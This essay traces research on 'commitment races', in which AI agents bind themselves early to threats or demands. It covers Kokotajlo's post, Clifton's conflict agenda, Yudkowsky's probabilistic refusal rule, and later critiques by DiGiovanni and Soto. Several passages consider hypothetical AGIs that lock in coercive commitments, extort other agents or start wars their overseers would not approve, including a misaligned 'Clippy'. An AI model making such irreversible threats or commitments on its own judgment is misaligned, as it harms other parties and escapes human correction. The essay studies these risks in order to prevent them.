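Alongside its second premise, *The Commitment Races problem* claims that early commitment can give a player control even in repeated games, where reputation has time to take effect, "as the folk theorem shows". Dai asked how the theorem showed this. Kokotajlo replied that he had not meant to suggest that it proved anything, and offered an intuition instead. If both players start by assuming that player 1 will punish player 2 forever for departing from player 1's preferred arrangement, player 1 will get that arrangement. Committing credibly and early in logical time is one way to create that assumption.

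If two players divide 12 units every day, and player 2 believes that refusing a share of 2 today means getting nothing on any later day, she accepts 2 every day. But it would be just as stable for player 1 to accept 2 for fear of the same punishment from her, or for both to take 6. The folk theorem shows that all of these arrangements can last. It doesn't show which one the players will reach, or that whoever commits first will get the one they want. The sentence about the theorem is still in the post.

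### Which premises carry the argument, and what was new

The fifth premise is the least controversial, because the simplest version of Chicken already satisfies it. The third is important in the acausal case, but a race can also happen between agents that consider only clock time. Most of the argument depends on the first and the fourth. If few agents give in to threats, and other agents know this, committing to an aggressive demand gains nothing. Yudkowsky later attacked the first premise. Even if agents do give in, the fourth premise requires the advantage of committing early to exceed the expected loss from committing badly. Neither the post nor the comments up to 2021 measured this tradeoff for any actual or proposed AI system. The sixth premise increases both the advantage and the loss, since a commitment that nobody can undo is more effective against an agent that gives in and more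 damaging if it turns out to be a mistake.

One reader at first took the post as another way of saying that it is hard to stop an AI from doing stupid things, but then recalled several groups of people who had ended up permanently punishing each other because they were coordinating on slightly different principles. Some of them had been trying hard to be rational. The comment gives no details that would let anyone check this, but the pattern is closer to the example of the two AGIs than to Chicken.

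Readers also noticed that many of the post's ideas were old. One had just begun Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* and found many of the core ideas in its second chapter. This reader assumed that Kokotajlo and most of his audience already knew this, and suggested that people working on the problem look there, and in academic game theory generally, for ideas they had missed. Kokotajlo corrected the ideas' date to 2009 after Dai reported finding the old discussions, which Dai described as mostly highly confused. Another reader responded to that date by quoting several pages of Parfit from 1984.

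Between them, Schelling, Parfit, Dai and Demski had already described the collision of commitments, the defensive commitment and the pressure to think less. Kokotajlo gave these ideas a common name and combined them into one argument that did not depend on an unusual decision theory. The races Dai described in 2016 and Demski described in June 2019 concerned updateless agents with limited computing power. Kokotajlo's version requires only agents that respond to incentives and can bind themselves, so it is also relevant to AI systems whose builders don't know about UDT.

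The example of the two AGIs is the most original part. Oesterheld had considered a similar case, in which cooperating agents give different weights to each other's goals, but those agents had not committed to punishing anyone. Kokotajlo's AGIs each adopt a policy many people would recommend, being firmly fair and refusing to be bullied, and that policy leads them into war. The example makes it harder to dismiss the problem as one that only aggressive agents face. It also means that teaching an AI to resist threats could make matters worse if other agents disagree with it about which requests are reasonable and which are threats.

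Kokotajlo left his hedges in the text of the post, which still ends with his statement that he is not certain this is a big problem. He thought that it might be, especially if acausal trade turns out to be real, and that solving bargaining might even prove more important than giving an AI the right values. He later added to the note at the top that the post had so far stood the test of time, and then that "as of September 2020" he considered this one of the most important things to be thinking about. He told a commenter that his estimate of its importance had only risen over the past year, but that he had made little intellectual progress on it. In February 2021 he led an online discussion on the subject. Its announcement, *Meetup* (2021), raised the questions of how dire the problem was, how to try to solve it, and how it related to bargaining and equilibrium selection more broadly.

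## How researchers on AI conflict adopted the problem, 2019 to 2023

Within months of Kokotajlo's post, the Effective Altruism Foundation, a small charity concerned with preventing suffering, had taken up the problem. Its research arm was the Foundational Research Institute. The Foundation's *Our plans for 2019* already gave its main focus as s-risks from advanced AI, meaning risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. In late 2019 the Foundation had a team of six, had just moved from Berlin to London, and wanted a new name. It said that the institute's name sounded too grandiose and that people confused the Foundation with another charity. It chose the name Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR).

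The group thought that s-risks could come from malice, accident or conflict, and it considered those from conflict among the most important and neglected. It was especially worried about threats against altruistic values by powerful AIs or by people using AI. If threateners target what an agent values, then threatening to create suffering may be the most effective way to coerce an agent that cares about preventing it.

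In its review of 2019, Center on Long-Term Risk's *Our plans for 2020* listed two public texts on s-risks from conflict, the 2019 post and a research agenda by Jesse Clifton. Clifton had discussed conditional commitments with Kokotajlo in the comments on the post, and Kokotajlo wrote some of the material from which Clifton developed the agenda. Kokotajlo also had a grant from the group's fund. The group's interest shows that specialists found the idea useful, but it is not independent confirmation that the idea is right.

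### The race in Clifton's agenda

Clifton was then studying for a doctorate in statistics and working part-time for the Foundation. His agenda appeared on the Alignment Forum in December 2019 and on the Foundation's website the following month. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020) concerns AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Clifton wanted to prevent what he called cooperation failures, which include wars, extortion and other interactions that leave everyone worse off than they needed to be. He expected that AI systems' ability to make credible commitments, modify themselves and model one another would change how such failures arise.

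Clifton discussed commitment races in the agenda's section on strategy and governance, introducing them with the game of Chicken. He wrote that AI systems, like the drivers in Chicken, may want to commit quickly to carrying out threats if others do not meet their demands. He added that their human overseers might want the same, a possibility Kokotajlo had not emphasised. A government that controls a powerful AI could enter such a race even if the AI had no inclination to.

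This version of the race is simpler than Kokotajlo's because it doesn't require updateless agents or logical time, and "first" can just mean earlier in ordinary time. The agenda covers acausal bargaining separately, in its last part. The simpler version was easier to connect with existing research on war and deterrence, but it left out Kokotajlo's most unusual claim, that an agent can lose the race by thinking about its rivals.

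It also raised a question about transparency. A country that watches its rival closely will probably notice if the rival starts to build a doomsday device, so the two are less likely to commit at the same moment. But transparency also makes commitments more rewarding, because a driver has less reason to throw out her wheel if nobody can see her do it. Clifton asked when each effect would be stronger and how the answer might help people design rules for AI.

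Schelling's bargaining by letter suggests part of an answer. The greatest danger there is that one side will learn of the other's commitment too late to adjust its own. A monitoring scheme that reports once a year might therefore be worse than either constant monitoring or no monitoring.

The agenda also contains a different reason for an AI to commit early, which would apply even if it had no rival yet. Other agents will believe an AI's commitment only if they understand the AI well enough to check it. Clifton asked whether AI systems that are becoming harder to understand would want to commit while others can still verify their commitments.

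Clifton also gave a reason against making commitments. An agent with limited computing power cannot consider every hypothesis about the world, so it may have missed the true one. A rational agent that suspects this should hesitate to bind itself to a plan based on its current model. Clifton treated this as a gap in decision theory, because the standard theory assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the true one. This part of his agenda comes close to the trade-off in Kokotajlo's fourth premise, but it does not measure either side.

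### Committing to a split instead of a demand

Clifton also sketched a way for two agents to avoid the collision. Each wants a prize and can commit to carrying out a threat unless the other gives up the whole prize. Each could instead commit to carrying out its threat only if the other refuses a particular split. If both do this and name the same split, neither has to carry out its threat.

An agent will prefer the careful commitment if its share of the split is worth more than it expects from the original contest. Suppose the prize is worth 1. If neither agent commits, they share the prize equally. If only one commits, that agent takes everything. If both commit, each loses 10. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each commits about 5% of the time and expects about 0.48, so both do better with an even split, which gives each 0.5.

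Clifton suggested using the value of this equilibrium to measure what each agent can expect from the contest. This works only if the agents have accurate beliefs about each other. If each thinks the other commits only one time in a hundred, each will reject any split that gives it less than 0.89, so no split can satisfy both. The careful commitment therefore appeals least to overconfident agents, who are the most likely to crash.

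The agents also need to choose the same split. Clifton recommended a bargaining solution such as the Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, but he acknowledged that this fails if the agents use different rules or estimate the payoffs even slightly differently. This is how Kokotajlo's two AGIs ended up at war. Clifton thought agents might do better to commit to a bargaining procedure with several offers than to a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal.

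People do not settle on one rule either. Clifton cited experiments in which human bargainers often agreed on divisions that neither of these two standard rules recommends, so an AI that learned to bargain by imitating people might acquire one or more other ideas of fairness. He also wanted researchers to test the commitment race on human players by giving them repeated chances to commit, measuring how soon they did so, and observing how others reacted. He asked whether players would commit to bargaining rather than to a threat if they had the option.

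### Too little and too much power to commit

Most scholars of war would find it odd to see the ability to commit as a danger. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that there are three plausible reasons why rational states might fight even though war is costly. They may have private information about their strength and a motive to misrepresent it, be unable to commit to a settlement, or be fighting over something they cannot divide.

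Clifton set the third reason aside using an example from the political scientist Robert Powell. Suppose two states both want a territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war for it, and the war would do 10 worth of damage to each. Each can then expect 40 from fighting. If they let a simulated war or a coin toss decide who gets the whole territory, each can expect 50. So they can avoid war without dividing the territory. But this works only if they can commit to accepting the result, since the loser has to give up the territory.

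An inability to commit can cause a war even between states that know everything about each other. In the forum version of the agenda posted for the Effective Altruism Foundation, a reply to a reader's question describes a state that is growing stronger and cannot promise to respect today's settlement once it is stronger. Suppose its chance of winning a war will rise from 50% this year to 80% next year. Its rival can get 40 by fighting now. If the rival waits, the growing state will be able to get 70 by fighting, so the rival will get at most 30. The rival therefore attacks now, although both states would have preferred a permanent split of 50 each.

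Clifton cited some experimental support for this from Quek (2017), who found that people playing a war game went to war much more often when nobody could enforce their commitments.

Researchers who wanted AI systems to cooperate better treated commitment as an ability that those systems need. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed a new research field to help people and machines improve their joint welfare. Allan Dafoe worked at the University of Oxford, and most of his coauthors worked at the AI company DeepMind. They named four abilities that cooperation requires: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions. They wrote that agents need commitments to overcome the temptation to go back on an agreement.

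One of their examples is a driver who blocks the road while waiting for a parking space, but who would gladly let other cars pass if their drivers could promise not to take the space. On a larger scale, countries could prepare better for pandemics if they could trust one another to keep sharing medical supplies in a crisis. In both cases, people fail to make a beneficial deal because nobody can rely on a promise. Dafoe and colleagues also warned that some abilities that help agents cooperate are close to those that help them coerce others, and that agents may find it hard to learn one without the other.

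Commitment races are an especially clear case of that overlap. The rising state needs to reassure the other side by binding itself to a treaty, while the driver in Chicken can put pressure on the other side by binding herself to going straight. An AI might make either commitment by editing the same piece of its code. Giving AI systems more or less power to commit will therefore not remove the risk of war alone, because less power makes treaties harder to keep and more power makes threats harder to resist.

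Human law deals with this by enforcing only some commitments. Clifton noted that courts enforce contracts, which seem to have made large gains from trade possible, but the law does not usually let people back up a threat by asking to be locked up if they fail to carry it out. He asked what would happen if people or machines could make any commitment they liked. A similarly selective system for AI would need somebody to decide which commitments count as threats, and the dispute over the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules shows how hard that decision can be.

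Clifton also knew that research on the subject could do harm. Better knowledge of how to make credible commitments might lead to more threats, or more effective ones. Critics had accused some Cold War strategists of making matters worse by naively applying idealised models of rationality, and Clifton wanted researchers to study that danger too.

### Clashing commitments without a race

In February 2021, Kokotajlo led an online discussion that connected commitment races with equilibrium selection and with "multi-multi alignment", the problem of making many AI systems serve many different people. The *Meetup* announcement did not explain the connection, but Clifton did a month later in an overview of his group's recent work.

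In that overview, the Center on Long-Term Risk listed five factors that could lead intelligent agents into conflict:

- uncertainty about each other's strength or resolve
- inability to commit to an agreement
- mistakes about what another agent has done, which lead to undeserved punishment
- incompatible commitments
- no wish to find a mutually beneficial agreement, or an active wish to do harm

The commitment race appears under the fourth factor, as one way agents might make incompatible commitments. The overview also describes a way that involves no hurry, in which two agents have different methods of choosing among acceptable agreements, perhaps because different developers trained them, and find this out only when they meet.

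The Center on Long-Term Risk reported some evidence for this second way from experiments with learning algorithms by Julian Stastny and colleagues. They used a game in which two players want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. The algorithm, LOLA, takes into account that the other player is learning too. When the researchers paired agents from separate training runs, the agents often reached an outcome that was worse for both than another available one. This did not happen in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which has only one obvious way to cooperate.

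These agents had each learned a habit that did not fit the other's. They had not bound themselves to anything and were not trying to commit before their opponents. The result therefore supports Kokotajlo's story of two AGIs with different ideas of fairness more than it supports his argument about haste. The failure is also much milder than a war, since the worst that can happen in this game is that the players miss out on a benefit.

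If haste is the main danger, developers should find ways to stop their AI systems from committing too soon. But slowing the systems down will not help if they have learned incompatible rules, unless they use the extra time to agree on a rule. The Center on Long-Term Risk focused on the danger of incompatible rules and suggested that developers might agree in advance on the standards their systems would use when bargaining.

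It also described a method called collaborative game specification, in which agents first agree on a formal model of their situation and then use it to reach a deal. The method closely resembles the conditional commitment that Clifton had suggested to Kokotajlo in 2019. The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledged that this method also leaves incompatible commitments possible, but thought that a shared model would give agents a clearer target for coordination. The center's separate work on safe Pareto improvements aimed to reduce the harm when agents do make incompatible commitments.

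Four of the five factors can cause a war between AI systems that faithfully serve the people who control them. Only the last, a lack of any wish to cooperate, would have to come from a failure to give an AI the right goals. In its appeal for donations, MIRI (2019) described its purpose as learning how to reliably "aim" future AI systems at known goals. Two of its researchers, Garrabrant and Demski, had done much of the work that led to Kokotajlo's post. But achieving that purpose would not by itself prevent a commitment race, because two perfectly aimed systems can have conflicting goals.

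Dai had asked in 2019 why people should solve such problems themselves instead of leaving them to a superintelligent AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk agreed that people with trustworthy AI assistants would be better placed to work on cooperation, but gave several reasons not to wait. People might lose control of AI before they had such assistants. Even if people kept control, the first trustworthy systems would have to bargain with one another over the design of their successors, and competition might move too fast for them to work out how to bargain well.

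### The classification of 2022

In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (September 2022), Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni turned the list of factors into a more systematic argument. Some people doubted that conflict between AGIs needed special research, because they thought an AGI clever enough to wage a catastrophic war would also be clever enough to avoid one. To judge how far this was true, Clifton and colleagues divided the causes of conflict between rational agents by whether better abilities to share information and make commitments would remove them. They believed their classification was exhaustive.

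| Cause | Example | Would sharing information and making commitments be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | Each side overestimates its chance of winning | Yes, if each can prove how strong it is |
| Inability to commit | A rising power cannot promise to respect a settlement | Yes, if it can bind itself |
| Miscoordination | Two sides have bound themselves to incompatible demands | No |
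| Conflict-seeking preferences | One side wants to harm the other | No |

A commitment race leads to miscoordination. Kokotajlo's two AGIs could be completely open with each other and fully able to keep their word, and still go to war. Their ability to keep their word is part of the problem, because a less reliable agent could back down. The race is a counterexample to the idea that conflict will disappear as AI systems get better at the things that prevent war between states.

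The first two causes might not disappear either. Clifton and colleagues wrote that proving things about a complicated program may take more computation than any agent has, and that competition between groups developing powerful AI at the same time may make it risky for any of them to adopt technology that would help them cooperate. The second obstacle resembles a commitment race in that each side acts too early or too cautiously because it cannot count on the others to wait. But it may leave agents without the power to commit, whereas agents in a commitment race use that power too soon.

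Clifton and colleagues also thought AI systems that try to do what their overseers want might still start a war that no overseer would have approved on reflection, for example because the developers had locked in a design that could not solve these bargaining problems. They concluded that two kinds of research looked most promising. One was to work out how AI systems should bargain, so that even well-intentioned ones would not lock in catastrophic decisions. The other was to find out how AI systems might come to want conflict, because people might be able to prevent this even in systems they had otherwise failed to control.

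Commitment races are a reason to do the first kind of research, since a well-intentioned AI can enter one. In a training programme for AI safety researchers, Clifton also supervised a project that started from Kokotajlo's post and proposed a waiting period before commitments become binding.

None of this work established that such conflicts were likely. In 2021 the Center on Long-Term Risk assumed that the chance of catastrophic conflict was high enough to justify concern, and noted that some very smart people disagreed. Clifton and colleagues also assumed that the expected losses were large enough to be worth thinking about, and said the case was stronger for people who prioritized preventing s-risks. They expected people to disagree mainly about how likely the different scenarios were, not about whether they were possible.

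They also credited Dafoe with naming the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis", the idea that sufficiently advanced AI systems will be extremely good at cooperating with one another. If the hypothesis is true, such systems will escape a commitment race or never enter one. The classification shows that being able to share information and keep promises would not be enough to achieve this. It does not settle whether a very capable agent would have some other ability that would be enough, such as the good sense not to commit itself before examining its situation.

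## The dispute over whether competent agents would race

Yudkowsky thinks sufficiently capable agents would stay out of commitment races. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, he wrote that races happen only between agents that in some sense "act like idiots" when they meet an opponent who seems committed. If he is right, making AI systems more capable should eventually remove the danger. DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (August 2023) cited Yudkowsky's comment as an example of a common mistake.

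### Refusing just often enough

Yudkowsky's example is the Ultimatum Game, in which two players can share $10 if they agree on how to split it. One player demands an amount, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. A responder who only compares $1 with nothing will accept $1, so a demander who has committed to taking $9 will get it.

Suppose instead that the responder thinks $5 each is fair. If she demands $6, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. She can then expect slightly less than $5, so she would have done no worse by asking for $5. More generally, he accepts a demand for d dollars with a probability just under 5/d:

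| Demand | Chance that he accepts | She expects | He expects | Lost on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0.00 |
| $6 | just under 83% | just under $5.00 | about $3.33 | about $1.67 |
| $9 | just under 56% | just under $5.00 | about $0.56 | about $4.44 |

Committing earlier doesn't help her, because his rule doesn't depend on when or how firmly she committed. In 2009 Yudkowsky had said only that an agent should refuse most logical threats. The later rule specifies how often to refuse, and unlike Parfit's threat-ignorer, an agent that follows it usually gives in to a demand that is only modestly excessive.

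The rule costs the responder money whenever it fails to deter a demander. Against a $6 demand, he would get $4 by always accepting, but the rule gives him only $3.33 on average. The average cost is at most about 86 cents per meeting, at demands of around $7. In return, the rule discourages large demands. Suppose every demander would ask for $9 from a responder who always accepted. The rule then leaves the responder better off unless more than 90% of them would still ask for $9.

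He can also use it when the stakes are higher. If a refusal started a fight that left each side $1,000 poorer, he could deter a demand for $6 by refusing about one time in a thousand. But he has to know how much she would lose in a fight. If she would in fact lose nothing, that refusal rate leaves her expecting $5.99, so she has good reason to ask for $6.

Yudkowsky added that he isn't locked into war with agents that demand $6, and doesn't look for ways to hurt them in return. This is the main difference from Kokotajlo's two AGIs, which had bound themselves to punish bullies heavily. One of them demanded 8 of 12 units of energy when the other thought 6 was fair. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the second AGI would accept with a probability just under three quarters. The first would expect 6 units and the second 3, so on average a quarter of the energy would be wasted, whereas the war destroyed all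 of it.

### When both sides are sincere

The AGI that demanded 8 units was applying a reputable rule of fairness, not bluffing. The same can happen in the Ultimatum Game. Suppose one player sincerely thinks $6 is her fair share, perhaps because she did more of the work that earned the $10. She asks for $6, and the other player accepts five times in six. Together they keep losing an average of $1.67 each time they meet, because neither thinks there is anything to correct.

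The result is worse if she follows the same rule. When it's his turn to make the demand, he asks for $5, but she thinks he deserves only $4. To keep him from expecting more than that, she accepts with a probability just under 4/5. Each of them then expects about $4, so together they lose about $2 on average. If they take turns, she averages about $4.50 and he averages about $3.67. Both would do better if they agreed on either idea of fairness, since an even split gives them $5 each and hers gives her $6 and him $4.

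She could drop her demand to $5 without losing anything when it's her turn to ask. But she would then be letting his idea of fairness determine her demand, and anyone who knew this would have a motive to hold an idea of fairness that favoured them. Yudkowsky's rule therefore removes the reward for making an unfair demand only if the two sides already roughly agree about what is fair. If they don't, it keeps the damage in proportion to the disagreement, which is still better than a war.

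### Ideal agents and the agents people will build

Kokotajlo agreed with nearly all of this. *The Commitment Races problem* is about consequentialists in his narrow sense, and a responder who turns down $4 because of how the offer came about isn't one. He thought agents worthy of the word "rational" would probably handle these cases safely, but he wasn't confident that the AGIs people actually build would be rational in that sense.

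He described several ways this could go wrong. Experts asked what rationality is will usually give CDT, EDT or the game theorist's advice to choose the best response to the other player, and developers might build one of these into an AI. An AI might also pick up such ideas from its surroundings early in its development, before it had good judgment. Or it might learn them because they work well when it acts alone, and it might already be thinking about commitment races by the time it could rewrite itself.

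Dai also wasn't sure that a good solution existed even in theory, or that it would look the way Yudkowsky expected if it did. He had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009, and he thought everyone who had worked on it had got stuck in roughly the same place. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one game, but Dai didn't know how to turn that into a decision theory, even one as informal as his own first descriptions of UDT. He thought the solution could just as plausibly be for everyone to try to win the race as cleverly as they can, or be some messy mixture of racing and trading. He worried that readers of the earlier exchange would think people already knew what an AGI should do and only had to make it do that.

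Yudkowsky conceded much of this, agreeing that there was a basic structural issue he didn't know how to resolve. He said he had been describing properties that a solution would need, which ruled out some proposals he considered naive. He had no good way to derive the solution from first principles. Another reader had asked whether TDT would produce his rule if given the Ultimatum Game, and his concession suggests that he had no derivation. He had worked backwards from the conviction that a sound agent can't lose $4 just because its opponent committed first.

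Kokotajlo accepted that perhaps no simple algorithm in the family that includes EDT and UDT can cope with a world of many different agents that learn about one another and rewrite themselves. Many ordinary people might do better in such a world than the best of those algorithms, so he suggested considering other kinds of agent. One would maximise expected value but never take an action that its built-in classifier labelled as letting the agent be exploited. An opponent might find an exploitative demand that the classifier missed, and an overcautious classifier would make the agent turn down good deals. Kokotajlo thought these difficulties might be manageable, since the classifier could treat as exploitation any demand that an opponent had found by searching through simulations of the agent.

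He also proposed that an AI keep thinking but put off detailed thought about what hostile agents might do, and that it learn from how different cultures have handled oaths and fairness.

He pointed out that the temptation to make aggressive commitments depends on how many other agents will give in. Under Yudkowsky's rule, a demander who can't tell responders apart and asks all of them for $9 gets $9 from those who give in and just under $5 on average from those who follow the rule. If the followers keep her average only a fraction of a cent below $5, even a few who give in make the demand worthwhile. If the followers accept half the time, she averages $4.50 from them and does better by asking for $5, as long as fewer than one in nine responders give in. This bigger margin costs a follower about 6 cents each time someone demands $9, so protecting everyone is fairly cheap if most responders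 take part.

Dai doubted that most agents would resist threats. He wrote that people give in to empty threats, that heroes in films often give in, and that governments often negotiate with terrorists. An AGI that learned from people or deferred to them might be no better. Kokotajlo answered that although most people would pay a ransom for a loved one, kidnapping isn't a major problem in most countries because governments suppress it. He expected AGIs to do better than people, squabbling a little and then setting up something like a stable government.

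Dai replied that the comparison with human society might be too reassuring. Today's exploiters have to keep their victims alive to work and can't make them so miserable that they rebel. A superintelligent exploiter could avoid both limits by demanding that its victims build an AGI with the exploiter's goals and hand everything over to it. Kokotajlo agreed that AGIs that defer to people would be about as competent at this as people are, and said that possibility accounted for a good part of his fear of terrible conflict. He remained optimistic overall but counted the problem among his highest priorities.

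### The mirror-image rule

DiGiovanni, who had helped Clifton classify the causes of conflict in 2022, thought Kokotajlo's classifier and Yudkowsky's rule had the same weakness. Both protect an agent from opponents who look at its policy and then choose their best response, but an opponent has the same reason as any other agent to avoid responding that way. It may expect to lose bargaining power if it compromises with other agents' demands, and so commit to demanding more than half.

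Such an opponent acts like the woman who sincerely believed that $6 was her fair share. Each person refuses to let their idea of fairness depend on the other's. An observer couldn't tell whether she had adopted hers out of conviction or because it was profitable. DiGiovanni stressed that an agent might make such a commitment because it looked profitable in advance, so the agent needn't be as obviously stupid as Yudkowsky's description implies.

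Kokotajlo replied that exploitation has to benefit the exploiter, so nobody can exploit an agent that never gives in. Other agents may still do terrible things to it, and if enough of them have already committed to doing so, resisting may not be worthwhile. DiGiovanni agreed. He also thought that few agents would want to make such commitments, because they would probably need extreme values and little to lose. But he didn't want to rely on that, since nobody knows what misaligned AIs might prefer.

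*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* sets out the argument more fully. DiGiovanni calls committing to a fair demand and rejecting unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness the "Fair Policy". He argues that this policy solves the problem only if either the other agent will choose its policy as a best response to yours, or nearly all agents capable enough to bargain over high stakes will also adopt the Fair Policy.

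He saw no reason to be confident of a best response, since an agent that follows the Fair Policy doesn't choose its own policy by best-responding. If the agents have to commit before they can communicate, the other possibility requires an even stronger condition, that they decide so similarly that each could treat its own choice of the Fair Policy as settling what the others do.

DiGiovanni gave several reasons to doubt this. Agents might have to bargain before they were capable enough for their methods to converge. Two agents might also accept the same decision theory as an ideal but describe the problem differently, pay attention to different evidence or take different shortcuts. The best way to bargain also depends on the other party. An AI that had first dealt with agents who gave in easily would learn a different style from one that had first dealt with hard bargainers, even though both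 had learned correctly from their experience.

A commenter answered that an agent can have a reason for restraint without such a close connection to its opponent. It might read the opponent's code and see that it will refuse a high demand, or have evidence that most agents accept only a roughly fair split. DiGiovanni replied that, by the same reasoning, an agent that sees a firm high demand has a reason to accept less. The commenter's point about evidence is harder to dismiss, because it gives moderation an advantage that doesn't depend on who reads whose code. DiGiovanni accepted a version of it, writing that fair demands are less risky because a wider range of agents will accept them. He expected smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but objected to specific arguments that made this look nearly certain.

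The same commenter asked why people couldn't leave these problems to AI. DiGiovanni thought they could leave some of them, but he argued that skill at other problems doesn't guarantee skill at this one, and that people might build bad decisions about commitments into early AGIs. He considered training an AI on the Fair Policy with no other protection to be one such decision.

### Meeting below the frontier

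An older proposal by Yudkowsky deals with the case where both sides are sincere. Each side starts with the split it considers fair and, if the other rejects it, makes a series of further offers. Each new offer is worse than the last for the side making it, and slightly worse for the other side too. They stop when their offers meet.

In the $10 game, suppose each step a side takes from its first offer lowers its own share by 50 cents and the other side's by 10 cents. He first offers $5 each, and she first offers $6 for herself and $4 for him. If both move at the same pace and may stop partway through a step, their offers meet where she gets $4.75 and he gets $3.75. They are certain to lose $1.50 between them, but each gets slightly more than his or her average from taking turns and sometimes refusing. She would not gain by claiming more at the start. If she had thought $7 was fair, she would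 have ended up with $4.50.

DiGiovanni granted that if both sides agree to this procedure, they avoid conflict without rewarding greed, but he objected that one side may not agree. He imagined an AI called Friendly, which shares human values, and a misaligned one called Clippy. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down without the procedure, and doesn't mind a fight very much. It also expects that if it takes part, Friendly will know the worst outcome is off the table and will demand more, so Clippy declines.

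Clippy's indifference to fighting also weakens the simpler rule. If a fight would leave Clippy with the equivalent of $4, Friendly has to refuse a demand for $6 half the time to hold Clippy to $5. If a fight would leave Clippy with $5 or more, even refusing every time won't hold Clippy to $5.

Friendly could promise not to demand more if Clippy takes part. To believe that promise, Clippy would have to know what Friendly would have demanded in a situation that never arose, which is harder to verify than an ordinary promise. DiGiovanni doubted that Clippy should be so confident that Friendly will back down, but thought this needed a separate argument. His favoured remedy, safe Pareto improvements, faces a similar difficulty.

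### Punishing someone's idea of fairness

Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on updatelessness about calculations, extended DiGiovanni's objection. Under Yudkowsky's rule, an agent punishes unfair demands. Soto argued that an opponent could instead check which idea of fairness you are using and punish you according to how far that idea is from the opponent's own.

Suppose she thinks $6 is her fair share and refuses to deal at all with anyone who thinks it should be less. He gets nothing if he keeps his idea of fairness and $4 if he adopts hers. If he responds to incentives, he adopts hers, just as Yudkowsky's rule was meant to make her adopt his. Soto argued that each policy is attractive for the same reason. An agent has to decide whether to shape its opponent's incentives or respond to those its opponent has set, and which is better depends on its prior beliefs about the opponent.

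Yudkowsky denied that superintelligences would play a game in which whoever picks the higher level of sophistication gets $9. He expected sufficiently smart agents to play in a way that gives their opponents no reason to try to be more sophisticated than they are. Against an opponent foolish enough to play the $9 game, he would refuse any offer below $9, whatever level it picked. But an agent that treats fools this way has to recognise them correctly, because two agents that each took the other for a fool would both hold out for $9.

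Soto agreed that a superintelligence could follow Yudkowsky's approach, and that most might, but asked why this was likely. He regarded the wish not to reward sophistication as itself a higher-level idea of fairness, and saw no reason why every superintelligence should share it. A young superintelligence might believe that most other agents were simulating it and adapting to what they found, and therefore want to be stubborn. Soto added that the outcome would also be bad for the agent that lost its share by refusing.

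In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (February 2024), Soto made a wider case against relying on superintelligence, in response to people who expected superintelligences to avoid such conflicts by being updateless. He argued that every agent faces the trade-off in Chicken, where letting its action depend on its opponent's avoids a crash but also lets the opponent steer its choice.

Soto argued that an agent can't solve the problem by learning everything and then deciding which facts to use. If that decision depends on all the facts, the opponent can still use it to steer the agent, and if it doesn't, the agent has in effect ignored what it learned. DiGiovanni had reached a similar conclusion about two updateless agents the year before. They may avoid overlooking a good compromise, but if neither lets its choice depend on the other's demand, they are still choosing simultaneously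 in Chicken, and they may start from different beliefs.

Yudkowsky replied that he didn't recognise updatelessness as a fear of information. An updateless agent can learn anything and then do what its past self would have wanted it to do with that knowledge, so the knowledge does no harm. Soto answered that he had meant the same thing, and that talk of agents being scared to learn was a simplification for lay readers. His trade-off concerns which facts an agent allows to affect its actions. Agents with different early beliefs will settle this trade-off differently, and their policies may conflict even if each agent's policy is the best one by its own standards.

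Yudkowsky seems right about a single agent, because knowledge can't hurt an agent that has already chosen the right way to respond to it. But this doesn't answer Soto's question of how two agents come to choose compatible responses.

Soto also challenged a common reason for trusting superintelligence, which is that it should solve problems that defeat people. He wrote that this expectation makes sense if the problem stays equally hard as the solver improves. That is true of beating a human at the board game Go, but not of beating a copy of yourself, which improves as fast as you do. He thought that reaching an efficient bargain was more like playing against the copy. Cleverer agents can find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to trick each other out of a little more. The comparison is imperfect because one side's win at Go is always the other's loss, whereas two bargainers both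 want to avoid a fight. Still, an optimist has to argue that skill at coordinating will grow faster than skill at cheating.

Soto considered whether natural selection or training would settle the matter. An agent that commits to being aggressive stakes everything on its early beliefs. Gamblers who stake only part of their money tend to outlast those who stake all of it on every favourable bet, and adaptable agents might similarly outlast stubborn ones. But adaptable agents might lose most of their resources to agents that exploit them. He thought it less than 50% likely that superintelligences would mostly converge on the same degree of updatelessness and easily reach efficient bargains without commitment races.

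One reader proposed a design that returns to Yudkowsky's rule. Two programs playing Chicken first try to agree on a joint plan, such as a fair coin toss to decide who swerves. If they fail to agree, each program limits its opponent's expected payoff to slightly less than the opponent would have received under the plan the program considers best for both. The opponent then does best by accepting that plan. Soto shared the intuition but repeated the earlier objection that the opponent might try to punish the program for its idea of what is best for both.

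### The claim that superintelligence can easily solve it

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, takes the optimistic side without relying on a shared decision theory. It argues that an agent needs to commit before it reads another agent's commitment, and before its own reasoning takes too much computation for anyone else to simulate, but that neither deadline is urgent. On this view, an artificial superintelligence (the ASI of the title) can think carefully about bargaining first and simulate other agents only after it has committed.

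Two such agents might still make demands that overlap slightly, so the post adds a rule to limit the damage. Suppose each commits to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each punishment triggers another, but they shrink at every step, so both sides end up with 47% and waste 6% of the pie.

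The extra punishment is meant to deter agents from gambling on high demands. Without it, an agent could demand 70% in the hope of meeting someone who asked for only 30%, and still keep 49% if it was wrong. But the punishment also makes larger disagreements very damaging to both sides. If both demand 60%, each gets 20%, and if both demand two thirds, neither gets anything. The post relies on superintelligences guessing each other's demands well, which is close to assuming that they already agree about fairness.

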